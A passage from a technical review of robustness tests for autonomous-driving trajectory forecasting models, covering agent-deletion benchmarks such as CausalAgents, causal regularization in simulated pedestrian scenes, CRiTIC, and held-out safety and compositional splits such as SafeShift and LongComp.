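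IoU does not account for the model's probabilities or the speed along each path. If one original path stops at a crosswalk and another drives straight through it, IoU can remain at 1 when the stopping path disappears after the deletion, because the other path already covers the same cells. Timing affects IoU only when it changes the distance covered. For example, if the only path shrank from 40 m to 20 m along the same line, IoU would be 0.5. The grid also makes IoU sensitive to small shifts, since a straight path close to the edge of a row of cells can move 0.2 m into the next row and lose all its overlap.

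In the IoU distributions for the three AV-only models, RemoveNoncausalEqual had the least effect, while RemoveCausal and RemoveNoncausal had much larger effects. Abs(Δ) follows the same pattern, so the difference between these deletions does not come merely from using the recording as the reference.

The other measure is the path-set minADE,

TS_minADE = min over i, j of L₂(original path i, new path j),

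where L₂ is the distance between two paths. With six paths on each side there are 36 pairs, and only the closest pair counts. A model could keep one path and replace the other five with something entirely different, and its score would still be zero. This makes the measure very lenient. A high value means that all the paths have moved, but a low value says little.

This measure also ranks the models differently from Abs(Δ). Under RemoveNoncausal, MultiPath++ scored 0.037 and SceneTransformer 0.103, whereas by Abs(Δ) MultiPath++ was about twice as sensitive as SceneTransformer. One possible reason is that MultiPath++ tends to keep at least one path almost fixed while others move. Wayformer had the lowest score under both RemoveNoncausal (0.014) and RemoveCausal (0.016). Roelofs and colleagues conclude that, by this measure, Wayformer reacts less to missing agents, whether they matter or not.

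### Misses, confidence and overlaps

Roelofs and colleagues also computed the standard scores before and after RemoveNoncausal, but only as averages, in which increases and decreases can cancel out. Miss rate rose for five of the six models, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and fell slightly for the joint SceneTransformer. Mean average precision, which takes confidence into account, fell for all six. The relative drop was 1% for Wayformer, 5% for MultiPath++ and 9% for MultiPath++-All.

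The overlap rate, which counts how often the most confident path would run into another object, hardly changed. It rose from 0.188 to 0.191 for MultiPath++ and from 0.187 to 0.194 for Wayformer, and the largest rise for any model was 0.011. These small changes don't show that the deletions have no bearing on safety. If the overlap count also leaves out the deleted agents, there are fewer objects to run into, so a model could predict worse paths without a higher overlap rate.

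Something similar seems to have happened in the August 2026 test that Navarro and colleagues built from the same labels. SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR had 23% to 35% higher minADE on the held-out scenes with background agents deleted than on their validation scenes, but 34% to 39% lower collision rates. The two sets of scenes also differ in other ways, so the deletion may not fully explain these results. It is safer to check the new predictions for collisions against all the agents in the original scene, including the deleted ones.

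### When the models are most sensitive

Roelofs and colleagues also grouped the scenes by the share of context agents they had deleted, the AV's speed, and the distance to the nearest deleted agent. ("Context agents" are those for which the Waymo task requires no forecast.)

All models became more sensitive as the share of deleted agents grew. SceneTransformer and Wayformer were the most robust on this measure, with SceneTransformer ahead once the share exceeded 40%.

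Sensitivity also rose with the AV's speed. SceneTransformer was the most robust below 45 mph, and above that there were too few scenes for a steady estimate. Some of the rise is a matter of scale. If a deletion makes a model misjudge the AV's speed by 5%, the average displacement over eight seconds is about 1 m at 5 m/s and about 4 m at 20 m/s. The model may therefore depend on irrelevant agents no more at high speed than at low speed. To separate the effect of scale from greater dependence on irrelevant agents, an evaluator could divide the change in each scene by the distance the AV travelled.

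Predictions usually changed less when all the deleted agents were far away. Wayformer was the most robust here, particularly at long range. SceneTransformer's results were much noisier, and it tended to react more to distant agents. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the cause is its shared coordinate system, in which faraway agents have large coordinate values. Wayformer and MultiPath++ use coordinates centred on the agent they are predicting. However, the architectures differ in many other ways, so confirming this would require testing a version of SceneTransformer with agent-centred coordinates. Part of the effect of distance also comes from the number of agents deleted, because a scene whose nearest irrelevant agent is 50 m away probably has few irrelevant agents to delete.

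### More training data

Roelofs and colleagues tested whether more data helps by training MultiPath++-All on random samples of 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the training set. They drew three samples of each size and averaged the results. The last row shows the full model's results from the earlier table, and all rows use RemoveNoncausal.

| Training data used | Original minADE (m) | After deletion (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative |
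|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 1.309 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 1.117 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 | 0.925 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

With ten times as much data, the original error fell by about a quarter and Abs(Δ) by half. This is better evidence than the comparison between designs because the architecture stays the same. About three quarters of the improvement in relative sensitivity came from increasing the data from 20% to 50%. Going from 50% to 100% lowered it by only three percentage points, so more recordings of the same kind may not reduce it much further. The last step, from 80% to 100%, is also ambiguous because Abs(Δ) fell slightly but the average error after deletion rose from 0.925 m to 0.945 m.

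### Deleting agents during training

An obvious way to make a model rely less on agents that don't matter is to remove some of them at random during training. The CausalAgents labels cover only validation scenes, so Roelofs and colleagues needed a rule that works without labels for the full training set. They tried two on MultiPath++-All. Drop Context deletes random context agents, and Drop Static Context deletes only stationary ones. They tested deletion probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 per agent and kept 0.1, which worked best.

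To train on labeled deletions, CausalAgents used the split of the validation set mentioned earlier and added several altered copies of each scene moved into training. It compared a baseline AV-only MultiPath++ with one trained on scenes from which non-causal agents were removed at random, again with probability 0.1. The table shows the effect of RemoveNoncausal in both experiments.

| Model | Original minADE (m) | After deletion (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative |
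|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++-All, baseline | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| with Drop Context | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| with Drop Static Context | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.183 | 22.3% |
| MultiPath++, baseline with added scenes | 0.395 | 0.408 | 0.150 | 38.0% |
| with non-causal agents dropped | 0.373 | 0.389 | 0.138 | 37.0% |

Drop Static Context cut the original error by 9% and Abs(Δ) by 19%, and the resulting model was more accurate on the altered scenes than the baseline was on the unaltered ones. Drop Context reduced sensitivity less and made the model less accurate, probably because it sometimes deletes an agent that matters, such as the car ahead, and leaves the AV braking for no visible reason. The stationary agents that Drop Static Context deletes are less likely to be causal. Drop Context has a slightly lower relative sensitivity (22.0% against 22.3%) because its larger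 original error lowers the ratio, but it is worse in every other column.

The labeled deletions had a smaller effect. Abs(Δ) fell by 8% and the relative figure by one percentage point, a difference that could easily come from the randomness of training. The two experiments used different models and test scenes, and labels were available for only a small part of the training data, so the results don't show that human labels are less useful than a simple rule. It is also unclear whether the baseline trained on the altered copies. If it did, it already had some of the treatment, and the comparison understates the benefit. Still, a team without labels can get a useful improvement from a rule that takes a few lines of code.

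### Four explanations for the sensitivity

Roelofs and colleagues suggest four reasons why the models react to irrelevant agents and offer some initial evidence for each. All four could be true at once, and none of the experiments isolates one of them.

*Overfitting.* A model may pick up patterns that hold only in its training scenes, such as a link between the AV's path and the number of cars in a distant parking lot. MultiPath++ began to overfit after 210,000 training steps, when its validation error started to rise. Roelofs and colleagues kept training it to a million steps and compared the two versions. They report that overfitted models are more sensitive to the deletions, and show a scene in which the later version needlessly slows the AV after the deletion. The improvement with more data is also consistent with overfitting.

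That can't be the full explanation, though. A false pattern that occurs in both the training and validation scenes makes a model more accurate on both, so validation error doesn't reveal it. Both sets come from the same cities and the same fleet, so they must share many such patterns. A model would still rely on these patterns even if training stopped at the right moment.

RemoveNoncausal leaves streets much emptier, and a model's predictions may change because such sparse scenes may be rare in training. In support of this, Roelofs and colleagues point out that sensitivity grows with the share of agents deleted. But it would also grow if each irrelevant agent had a small influence on the prediction, because deleting more agents would remove more of that influence.

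Two other results are mild evidence against sparsity as the main cause. Predictions should get worse in unfamiliar scenes, but MultiPath++'s predictions improved in 43.0% of scenes, by an average of about 0.14 m, roughly the same as the average deterioration in the rest. Deleting agents during training also helped, even when the training scenes were far less sparse than the test scenes. Deleting one agent in ten leaves about 36 in a scene of 40, and the higher deletion rates, which do produce sparse streets, worked less well. A more direct check would be to measure the models' accuracy on recorded scenes that were nearly empty to begin with. If the models do well there, emptiness alone isn't the problem.

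*Inferring the road from other agents.* A row of parked cars shows where the kerb is, and a model might learn to use the cars instead of the map. All the models received a detailed map and the state of the traffic signals, so they had no need to do this. The evidence that some did so anyway consists of individual scenes. After the deletion, some of MultiPath++'s predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road, and one of SceneTransformer's made an implausibly wide right turn where stationary cross traffic had been.

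RemoveStatic is a broader test, and its results are mixed. If the models used parked cars as a substitute for the map, deleting those cars should raise the average error. The error rose by about 3% for both versions of MultiPath++ and by 2% for Wayformer, but it fell for all three SceneTransformer models, by 6% for the joint one. The explanation may therefore hold for MultiPath++ but not for SceneTransformer, where stationary agents seem to have hurt predictions at least as often as they helped. RemoveStatic is an imprecise test of this explanation because some of the agents it deletes are causal. Deleting only stationary non-causal agents, and repeating the test with the map removed, would give a clearer answer.

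A small change in the input can change which modes a model predicts, where a mode is a distinct option such as going straight or turning left. This can happen because the models predict only six paths, which may not cover every plausible mode. Training rewards the path closest to the recording, so a model may use several paths for different speeds along one route and leave out a turn altogether.

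This explanation fits the pattern of results best. Many scenes barely change and a few change by several metres because minADE stays low as long as one path takes the right option and jumps when none does. The explanation also accounts for the improvements. In one scene, SceneTransformer included the option of driving forward, which is what the AV did, only after the deletion. When Roelofs and colleagues inspected the most sensitive scenes by hand, they found missing options among the largest failures. Since they picked those scenes for the size of the change, the finding applies to extreme cases and may have little bearing on ordinary scenes, where minADE shifts by 5 cm. The explanation also doesn't cover why a parked car influenced the selection at all, so one of the other three explanations is still needed.

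## Checking whether a deletion test measures understanding of interactions

Liu and colleagues question an assumption behind all four explanations, that the models were wrong to react when agents disappeared. They argue that some of the deleted agents did affect the AV, so a changed prediction may have been reasonable. In their view, CausalAgents therefore makes models look much more fragile than they are. They also think the models' main weakness is reacting too little to agents that matter. If they are right, a model could score well on CausalAgents because it barely takes other road users into account.

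### How the recorded path could stop being the right answer

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a cyclist influences a car only through a bus. Suppose the bus brakes for the cyclist and the car brakes for the bus. A labeler marks the bus as causal but may well leave out the cyclist, since Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labelers to follow such chains. The benchmark would then delete the cyclist, even though the car would not have braked without her.

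This can spoil the test if the bus starts braking only after the one second of history that the model receives. The deleted cyclist may then have been the only sign that the bus would brake. If so, predicting that the car will keep driving steadily is sensible, but the model gets a large error for it. If the bus is already braking during that second, the model still has good reason to predict that the car will slow down, because the bus stays in the altered scene with its recorded track.

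The other objection is that labelers judge agents one at a time, while RemoveNoncausal deletes all the non-causal ones at once. In pedestrian simulations by Liu and colleagues, removing two or more neighbours together often changed the tracked pedestrian's path, even though removing any one of them alone had made almost no difference.

This simulation probably overstates the problem for CausalAgents. It counts two people blocking the same gap as non-causal, but labelers would most likely have marked both as causal.

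The CausalAgents results also limit how much either objection can explain. If models were reacting sensibly to deleted agents that did matter, their predictions should have moved away from the recorded path, raising the error. But for MultiPath++, falls in error largely cancelled the rises, leaving a mean rise of only 0.019 m. If unjustified reactions raise and lower the error about equally, justified ones account for only this net rise, which is 13% of Abs(Δ). This rough estimate doesn't fit the claim that the benchmark greatly exaggerates the problem.

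### Rerunning a scene without one pedestrian

A simulator can run the same scene again with one person missing. Liu and colleagues used ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a set of rules under which each simulated pedestrian walks towards a goal and adjusts their velocity to avoid collisions, expecting others to do the same. They ran each scene with everyone present, then again without neighbour *i*. The causal effect of that neighbour is

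E(i) = ‖y − y(i)‖,

where y is the target pedestrian's path in the full scene, y(i) is the path without neighbour *i*, and the bars stand for the average distance between the two paths.

In this version of ORCA, pedestrians notice only people who are nearby and within a 210° field of view. The simulator therefore knows who could see whom at each moment, which allows Liu and colleagues to sort neighbours into categories:

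- A *non-causal* neighbour has an effect below 0.02.
- A *direct causal* neighbour has an effect above 0.1, and the target pedestrian saw them at least once.
- An *indirect causal* neighbour also has an effect above 0.1, but the target pedestrian never saw them, so the influence must have passed through someone else.

Neighbours with effects between 0.02 and 0.1 belong to no category.

A forecasting model has its own estimate of each effect, which is the distance its prediction moves when neighbour *i* is deleted from the input. Average causal error (ACE) compares this estimate with the true effect:

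ACE = (1/K) Σᵢ | ‖ŷ − ŷ(i)‖ − E(i) |,

where ŷ and ŷ(i) are the model's predictions with and without neighbour *i*, and K is the number of neighbours. Suppose that removing someone shifts the true path by 0.60 m on average and the predicted path by only 0.10 m. The causal error for that neighbour is 0.50 m. ACE compares only the size of the two shifts, so a model that moves its prediction 0.60 m to the left when the true path moves 0.60 m to the right has no causal error at all.

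Liu and colleagues trained six forecasting models on 20,000 simulated scenes and tested them on 2,000 others. Each model saw eight time steps and predicted a single path for the next twelve. In the table, prediction error is the average distance between the predicted and true paths in unaltered scenes. The last row follows from the definitions rather than from an experiment.

| | Prediction error | ACE, non-causal | ACE, direct causal | ACE, indirect causal |
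|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range over the six models | 0.237–0.329 | 0.024–0.049 | 0.330–0.723 | 0.354–0.724 |
| Most accurate model | 0.237 | 0.031 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| Model with the lowest ACE on causal agents | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| A model that ignores all neighbours | – | below 0.02 | average true effect | average true effect |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are already partly robust to the removal of non-causal agents. They also compared AutoBot's estimated effects with the true ones and found that most were too small, especially for indirect causal neighbours. Measured by ACE, each model did worse on indirect neighbours than on direct ones, but by 19% at most, and the most accurate model's two errors are practically equal.

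### Why a blind model does well on non-causal agents

A model that ignores its neighbours makes the same prediction whichever one is removed, so it estimates every effect as zero. Non-causal neighbours have true effects below 0.02 by definition, so this model's ACE for them must also be below 0.02, which is lower than for any of the six trained models.

Low errors for non-causal agents don't show that a model understands which agents matter. Liu and colleagues point out that these errors are about ten times smaller than those for causal agents, but that comparison has the same weakness, because a model can't underestimate a tiny effect by much. The blind model would have the most lopsided errors.

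The individual results show a similar pattern. The model with the lowest ACE for direct and indirect causal neighbours has the highest ACE for non-causal ones. It seems to respond more to other people in general, including those who have no influence. The most accurate forecaster in ordinary scenes has the largest errors on causal neighbours, so its accuracy there did not reveal the problem. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but an evaluator who ranked them by non-causal error alone would put the model most responsive to real influences last.

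### How far the simulation applies to traffic

Defenders of CausalAgents can reply that the simulation was more likely to find robustness because Liu and colleagues removed one neighbour at a time, whereas RemoveNoncausal may remove 35 agents from a scene of 40. A model could barely react to each missing agent and still change its forecast when dozens disappear. The CausalAgents results suggest that this happens, since the models' forecasts changed much less under RemoveNoncausalEqual, which removes fewer agents.

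The number of predicted paths also matters. Because ORCA always produces the same future from the same starting scene, Liu and colleagues had each model predict a single path. The models in CausalAgents predict six, and some of their largest failures occurred when a deletion removed an option, such as a right turn, from all six. A single-path model can't fail this way because it predicts no alternatives.

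The scenes also contain a very different mix of agents. A standard simulated scene has about 13 pedestrians, of whom 1.3 are non-causal, 8.4 direct causal and 0.5 indirect causal. In CausalAgents, 87% of agents in an average scene are non-causal. A model trained on scenes with so few non-causal agents has little opportunity to learn false patterns from irrelevant agents such as parked cars.

ORCA also models pedestrian movement poorly. On ETH-UCY, a standard set of pedestrian recordings, its average error was 1.28 m, compared with 0.51 m for AutoBot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the field of view may make the simulated paths less natural, and that removing groups of agents could have more complex effects than removing individuals.

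The simulation therefore doesn't refute the sensitivity that Roelofs and colleagues measured. Its more useful finding is that models can underreact to people who influence the motion being predicted. A test that deletes only non-causal agents would miss this. The finding also comes from simulated pedestrians, but such a test would miss underreaction to cars for the same reason.

### Training a model on the size of each influence

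Since the simulator supplies the true effects, Liu and colleagues also used them for training. A forecasting network turns each scene into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, before it predicts a path. They reason that removing a neighbour should change the embedding a lot if the neighbour is important and hardly at all if it is irrelevant. They measure the change by cosine distance, d(i) = 1 − cos(p, p(i)), where p and p(i) are the embeddings with and without neighbour *i*.

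*Causal contrastive regularization* needs only yes-or-no labels. It adds the following term to the training loss:

L = −log [ exp(d⁺/τ) / (exp(d⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(dₖ/τ)) ].

Here d⁺ is the distance after removing a causal neighbour, the dₖ are the distances after removing non-causal ones, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as d⁺ grows relative to the others, but it doesn't distinguish a causal neighbour that shifts the path by 20 cm from one that shifts it by 2 m.

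*Causal ranking regularization* uses the measured effects. It takes two neighbours with E(i) < E(j) and adds

L = max(0, d(i) − d(j) + m),

where m is a small margin, set to 0.001. If the less important neighbour has a distance of 0.010 and the more important one 0.004, the loss is 0.007, and training pushes the two towards the right order. If the distances are 0.002 and 0.004, the order is already right by more than the margin and the loss is zero.

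Both methods reduced AutoBot's causal error in simulation, and ranking did so for both small and large effects. Ranking also generally gave the lowest prediction error in two unfamiliar settings, a denser crowd and a narrow street.

Real recordings contain no measured effects, so Liu and colleagues then trained AutoBot to forecast real paths and rank simulated influences at the same time. The table gives average error in metres. For the "Simulated scenes added" row, they mixed ORCA scenes into ordinary training. For the row below it, they also dropped non-causal agents at random, as Roelofs and colleagues had proposed.

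| Training method | ETH-UCY, 25% of data | ETH-UCY, 50% | ETH-UCY, all | NBA players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot alone | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.562 |
| Simulated scenes added | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.507 | 0.567 |
| Non-causal agents dropped | 0.539 | 0.523 | 0.508 | 0.569 |
| Contrastive | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.550 |
| Ranking | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.544 |

AutoBot trained with ranking on a quarter of the real data matched standard AutoBot trained on all of it. Dropping non-causal agents during training gave no such benefit, perhaps because it teaches a model only which agents to ignore. But the gains from ranking are small in absolute terms and may shrink when a model can predict several paths. On JRDB, a dataset for robots moving among people, ranking cut another model's error by 10% with one path (from 0.379 to 0.342 m) but by only 3% with five (from 0.272 to 0.264 m).

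### CRiTIC and the price of ignoring other agents

CRiTIC, which Ahmadi and colleagues built on MTR, learns for itself which agents to ignore. One network infers causal links between agents and gives each pair a link strength between 0 and 1. A penalty during training keeps the share of strong links low. When a link is weak, the model receives mostly random noise instead of information about that agent, so attending to the agent helps little.

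In a side task, the network hides parts of some agents' tracks and reconstructs the missing parts from linked agents. This is based on *Granger causality*, under which X causes Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y's future. That standard is weaker than the one in CausalAgents, because two cars responding to the same traffic light can help predict each other even though neither influences the other.

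After training, the user can choose how many links to keep. The table shows results under RemoveNoncausal for versions that predict only the AV, with distances in metres.

| Model | Links kept | Original minADE | After deletion | Abs(Δ) | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | no link filter | 0.339 | 0.360 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC | 20% | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC | 4% | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.039 | 9.9% |

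Relative sensitivity fell by more than half, from 21.5% to 9.9%, but the original error rose by 15%. MTR's error after the deletion (0.360 m) was still lower than the 4% version's error before it (0.389 m), so on these scenes a planner would be better off with the less robust model, at least by average error.

The fewer links CRiTIC keeps, the more robust it appears. In a scene with 40 agents, keeping 4% of links leaves each agent connected to one or two others on average, whereas labelers marked about five causal agents in a scene of that size. Ahmadi and colleagues note that a model with no links, which would ignore all other agents, would score as 100% robust, and they warn against judging robustness without considering how much the model attends to other agents.

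Two results suggest that CRiTIC does more than ignore its neighbours. With all links restored, it was still less sensitive than the models it was compared with, so part of the improvement came from training. Its links also matched the human labels clearly better than chance, though still far from perfectly. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.373, while random guessing would score about 0.13 if 13% of the agents are causal.

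On the standard WOMD test, CRiTIC's minADE was 0.6025 m, about the same as MTR's 0.6050 m. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the task and on how many links the user keeps.

Ahmadi and colleagues also tested whether CRiTIC performs better in new places. They used INTERACTION, a dataset from 11 locations around the world, and evaluated the models on locations and road layout types absent from training. The table gives average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE).

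| Model | ADE, training domain | ADE, new domain | Gap | FDE, training domain | FDE, new domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| CRiTIC | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.56 |

The CRiTIC paper reports an improvement of up to 29% in cross-domain performance, based on a reduction in the ADE gap between domains from 0.28 to 0.20. More than half of that reduction came from CRiTIC doing worse than MTR in the training domain. In the new domain, CRiTIC's ADE was only 7% lower than MTR's, and its FDE was the same. A smaller gap helps predict how a model will behave elsewhere, but how well the car drives in a new domain depends on the size of the error there.

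### Why causal deletions need a different score

Abs(Δ) is a poor score for RemoveCausal, the obvious test for catching a blind model, because the recorded path may no longer be the right answer once the causal agents are deleted. A model that sensibly changes its forecast can then get a large error, while a blind model keeps its old forecast and its low error. Ranking models by how little their error changes would therefore put the blind model first.

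*Super Agents and Confounders* shows how easily this can happen. It tests MTR and EDA on the CausalAgents labels, with and without an *information bottleneck*, a component that limits how much information about surrounding agents reaches the rest of the network. The table shows relative Abs(Δ), averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Causal agents deleted | Non-causal agents deleted | Ratio |
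|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% | 4.9 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% | 5.0 |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% | 4.3 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% | 4.4 |

The paper counts the lower figures in both columns as improvements. That is reasonable for non-causal agents, but for causal agents a lower figure may mean that the model has become less responsive to people it should respond to. The ratio of the two sensitivities hardly changed, which suggests that the bottleneck reduced the influence of all agents about equally. The paper also concludes that the bottleneck does not help models tell causal agents from non-causal ones.

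The non-causal sensitivity of 12.7% for MTR here is also lower than earlier figures for the same design. Ahmadi and colleagues found 21.5% for a version trained only on the AV and 19.5% for one trained on several agents. Differences in training can evidently matter as much as the changes these papers test.

The recorded path has one legitimate use after a causal deletion, which is to measure how much useful information the model was getting from the deleted agents. This use assumes that the agents are still in the scene and are missing only from the model's input. *Super Agents and Confounders* makes this measurement by deleting all surrounding agents at once, in scenes with at most 24 of them. The deletion raised minADE from 0.700 to 0.893 m for MTR and from 0.673 to 0.841 m for EDA. A model that ignored other agents would show no increase, so a larger increase here is evidence that the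 model had been making good use of them.

### Pairing the two deletions

To test selectivity, an evaluator can delete non-causal agents and, separately, causal agents from the same scenes, then compare the model's predictions after each deletion with its original predictions instead of with the recording. The IoU measure from CausalAgents can make this comparison.

| Model | After non-causal deletion | After causal deletion |
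|---|---|---|
| Ignores all other agents | No change | No change |
| Reacts to any missing agent | Large change | Large change |
| Relies mainly on agents that matter | Little change | Large change in many scenes |

The best pair to compare in the existing benchmark is RemoveNoncausalEqual and RemoveCausal. RemoveNoncausal deletes many agents, which can hide a model's greater sensitivity to causal agents. For example, MultiPath++'s predictions changed more under RemoveNoncausal (0.037) than under RemoveCausal (0.024), as measured by path-set minADE.

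To rule out a preference for nearby agents, the evaluator should choose non-causal agents at distances from the AV similar to those of the causal agents, where the scene has any. Reporting the two changes separately also helps, because their ratio can look excellent when both are tiny, and it would be zero divided by zero for a model that ignores other agents.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests for planning software. One deletes stationary objects well clear of the car's path, and the other changes an object that matters, for instance by making the vehicle ahead brake. Changing an agent has an advantage over deleting it because we can usually say that the car should slow down, even if we don't know the exact path it should take.

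The same paper warns against choosing which objects to delete with the measure the model uses to ignore them. If an evaluator deleted only the agents that CRiTIC had already cut off, its predictions would barely change and the model would look nearly perfect. Human labels avoid this circularity because they don't depend on the model.

### Recent results with the same labels

Few new forecasting designs have gone through these tests. Since 2025, researchers have used the labels mainly to examine MTR and EDA, to score traffic simulators, and to build the BackgroundAgents split of Navarro and colleagues.

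*Super Agents and Confounders* used Shapley values to sort surrounding agents into those that improved a model's forecast and those that made it worse. For MTR, human-labeled causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and non-causal agents were no different from chance. For QEANet, a model trained on the nuScenes driving dataset, repeated runs of a single copy gave consistent results, but which agents were helpful varied across five copies with different random starting points almost as much as random guesses would.

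An agent's Shapley value here depends on one recorded path, so a relevant agent can look harmful if the driver did something unusual. This noise may explain part of the weak match with the labels. It doesn't easily explain the disagreement between copies, because they were all tested on the same recordings. So two copies of a model may have similar average sensitivity but fail in different scenes, and an evaluator who tests one copy learns little about where another will fail.

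Schofield and colleagues tested reactions more directly by making the AV replay its recorded path. In one scene, the AV stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. When the simulator had also controlled the AV, both cars had gone through. With the agents that Waymo's challenge normally scores, the researchers found a marked loss of realism in 16.7% of scenes. Adding the human-labeled causal agents raised this to 24.8%, so the standard selection had missed many of the failures.

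### Obtaining a right answer for a changed scene

Two recent benchmarks are designed to supply the path missing from a real recording. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA to run each scene three times. The first run contains an event, such as the vehicle ahead braking, and the car's original motion. The second repeats the event but changes the car's speed, and the third keeps the changed speed but leaves out the event. Comparing the last two runs separates the event's effect from that of the car's own motion. This matters because the vehicle ahead appears to grow larger when the car speeds up, much as it would if that vehicle were braking.

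The result is exact only for a world in which everything else replays identically. A bus in the replay can't respond to the changed car, so the chains of influence that concerned Liu and colleagues never arise. ORCA's pedestrians respond to one another, but they move less like real people.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) instead starts from real driving, and tests models that both answer questions about a scene and plan a path. When a what-if question implies that the car should behave differently, the benchmark supplies a synthetic path, checked for collisions and for staying on the drivable area, and measures the average distance between that path and the model's. *CausalDriveBench* calls these paths references and does not claim that they are ground truth. A driver could have taken the reference path, but several others may be just as good, and a model that chooses one of those is still penalized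 for its distance from the reference.

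## Creating a controlled shift by holding out part of the data

Re-splitting a dataset avoids most of the difficulty of finding the right answer for a changed scene, because the test scenes usually keep the paths that people actually drove or walked. The evaluator changes only which scenes are used for training and which for testing. Navarro and colleagues describe any such test with two functions. A characterization function *c* turns each scene *s* into a description *c*(*s*), such as a count of agents or a danger score. A splitting function *f* uses that description to assign the scene to the SEEN part, for training and validation, or the UNSEEN part, for testing.

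Suppose *c* counts the cyclists in each scene and *f* withholds the 15% of scenes with the most. The model still trains on scenes with one or two cyclists, so the test measures how it handles larger groups. If *f* instead withholds every scene with a cyclist, the split has the same description, but the training data contains no cyclists.

The data format and track quality stay constant, but other things still change. For example, streets with many cyclists probably have slower traffic and more junctions, and splitting the data by number of cyclists doesn't control for either.

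### Scoring scenes by what could have gone wrong

Recorded traffic contains few collisions or near misses, partly because drivers act early to prevent them. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) searched WOMD for scenes where early action had hidden a danger.

They first scored each agent's recorded motion. Individual features describe the agent alone, for example its speed, its acceleration and how far it departs from the speed limit. Social features describe a pair of agents. They include the time to collision, the braking needed to avoid a crash, and the difference between the times at which the two agents reach the point where their paths cross. SafeShift inverts features such as time to collision, so that a larger value always means more danger, and takes the highest value each feature reaches during the scene. The score of agent *i* is then

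Score(i) = w₁ · F(i) + Σⱼ w₂ · G(i, j),

where F(i) lists the individual maxima, G(i, j) lists the social maxima for agent *i* and another agent *j*, and w₁ and w₂ are weights from earlier research. A scene's score is a weighted sum over its agents. Agents close to one that needs a forecast count for more, and SafeShift adjusts the total for the number of agents so that a busy street doesn't rank high merely for being busy.

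The second step is counterfactual re-scoring. SafeShift lets agent *i* continue along its lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while every other agent moves as recorded. Suppose the recording shows a car braking smoothly to a safe stop behind another car that is slowing for a crosswalk. If the rear car instead keeps its speed, the two collide and the score rises. Extrapolating both cars would miss the danger, because the front car would no longer slow down. SafeShift gives each agent the higher of its recorded and counterfactual scores.

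Stoler and colleagues held out the top-scoring 20% of about 170,000 scenes. They tested MTR and A-VRNN, a recurrent model, on this split, a random split, and a split based on clusters of similar scenes. They defined collision rate as the average number of other agents whose recorded paths a predicted path hits.

| Split | Recorded tracks, validation → test | MTR, validation → test | A-VRNN, validation → test |
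|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.057 → 0.058 |
| Clusters | 0.009 → 0.007 | 0.060 → 0.051 | 0.062 → 0.049 |
| Safety score | 0.005 → 0.017 | 0.044 → 0.100 | 0.042 → 0.099 |

Under the safety split, both models' collision rates more than doubled. MTR's average displacement error rose only from 0.72 m to 0.74 m, so the effect would not have been visible in a benchmark based on displacement alone.

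The first column shows that even the recorded tracks "collided" more than three times as often in the test scenes. This is expected, since recorded collisions and narrow gaps are part of the score that selected those scenes. Where agents pass close to one another, the same 0.7 m error is more likely to produce a collision, so MTR may have predicted about as well as before. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that MTR predicts less accurately in unfamiliar scenes, though a planner would still have to handle the extra false or missed conflicts.

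Selecting test scenes by recorded motion had more effect than adding the counterfactual step. When Stoler and colleagues used recorded motion alone, MTR's collision rate rose from 0.041 to 0.088. With the full method, which includes the counterfactual step, it rose from 0.044 to 0.100.

They also tried to make the models safer by giving high-scoring agents more weight in training, supplying the counterfactual score as an input, and adding a loss that favors collision-free paths. MTR's test collision rate fell by 14%, to 0.086, while its average error rose from 0.74 m to 0.89 m. Its validation collision rate fell by a similar proportion, to 0.037. These changes made MTR's paths less likely to collide in general but didn't reduce its sensitivity to the shift, since the test collision rate was about 2.3 times the validation rate both before and after.

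### New combinations of familiar situations

A single danger score combines many properties, so two scenes can score the same for unrelated reasons. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) instead describes each situation along two axes. The *ego context* covers the predicted agent's motion and nearby map features such as lanes and stop signs. The *social context* covers nearby agents, for example whether one is ahead or crossing and how fast the gap is closing.

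*LongComp* tests models on combinations of two contexts that are missing from the training data. In its *closed-world* test, both contexts appear in training, but never together. For example, the training data might include left turns on empty roads and straight driving past oncoming cars, but no left turns across oncoming traffic. In its *open-world* test, at least one of the two contexts is absent from training, as it would be if the data included no left turns at all.

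To build these tests, Stoler and colleagues took about 500,000 agents from WOMD and computed 346 numbers describing each agent's ego context and 1,443 describing its social context. They used only each agent's observed history, so its future path could not influence the grouping. Small neural networks compressed each list to 16 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

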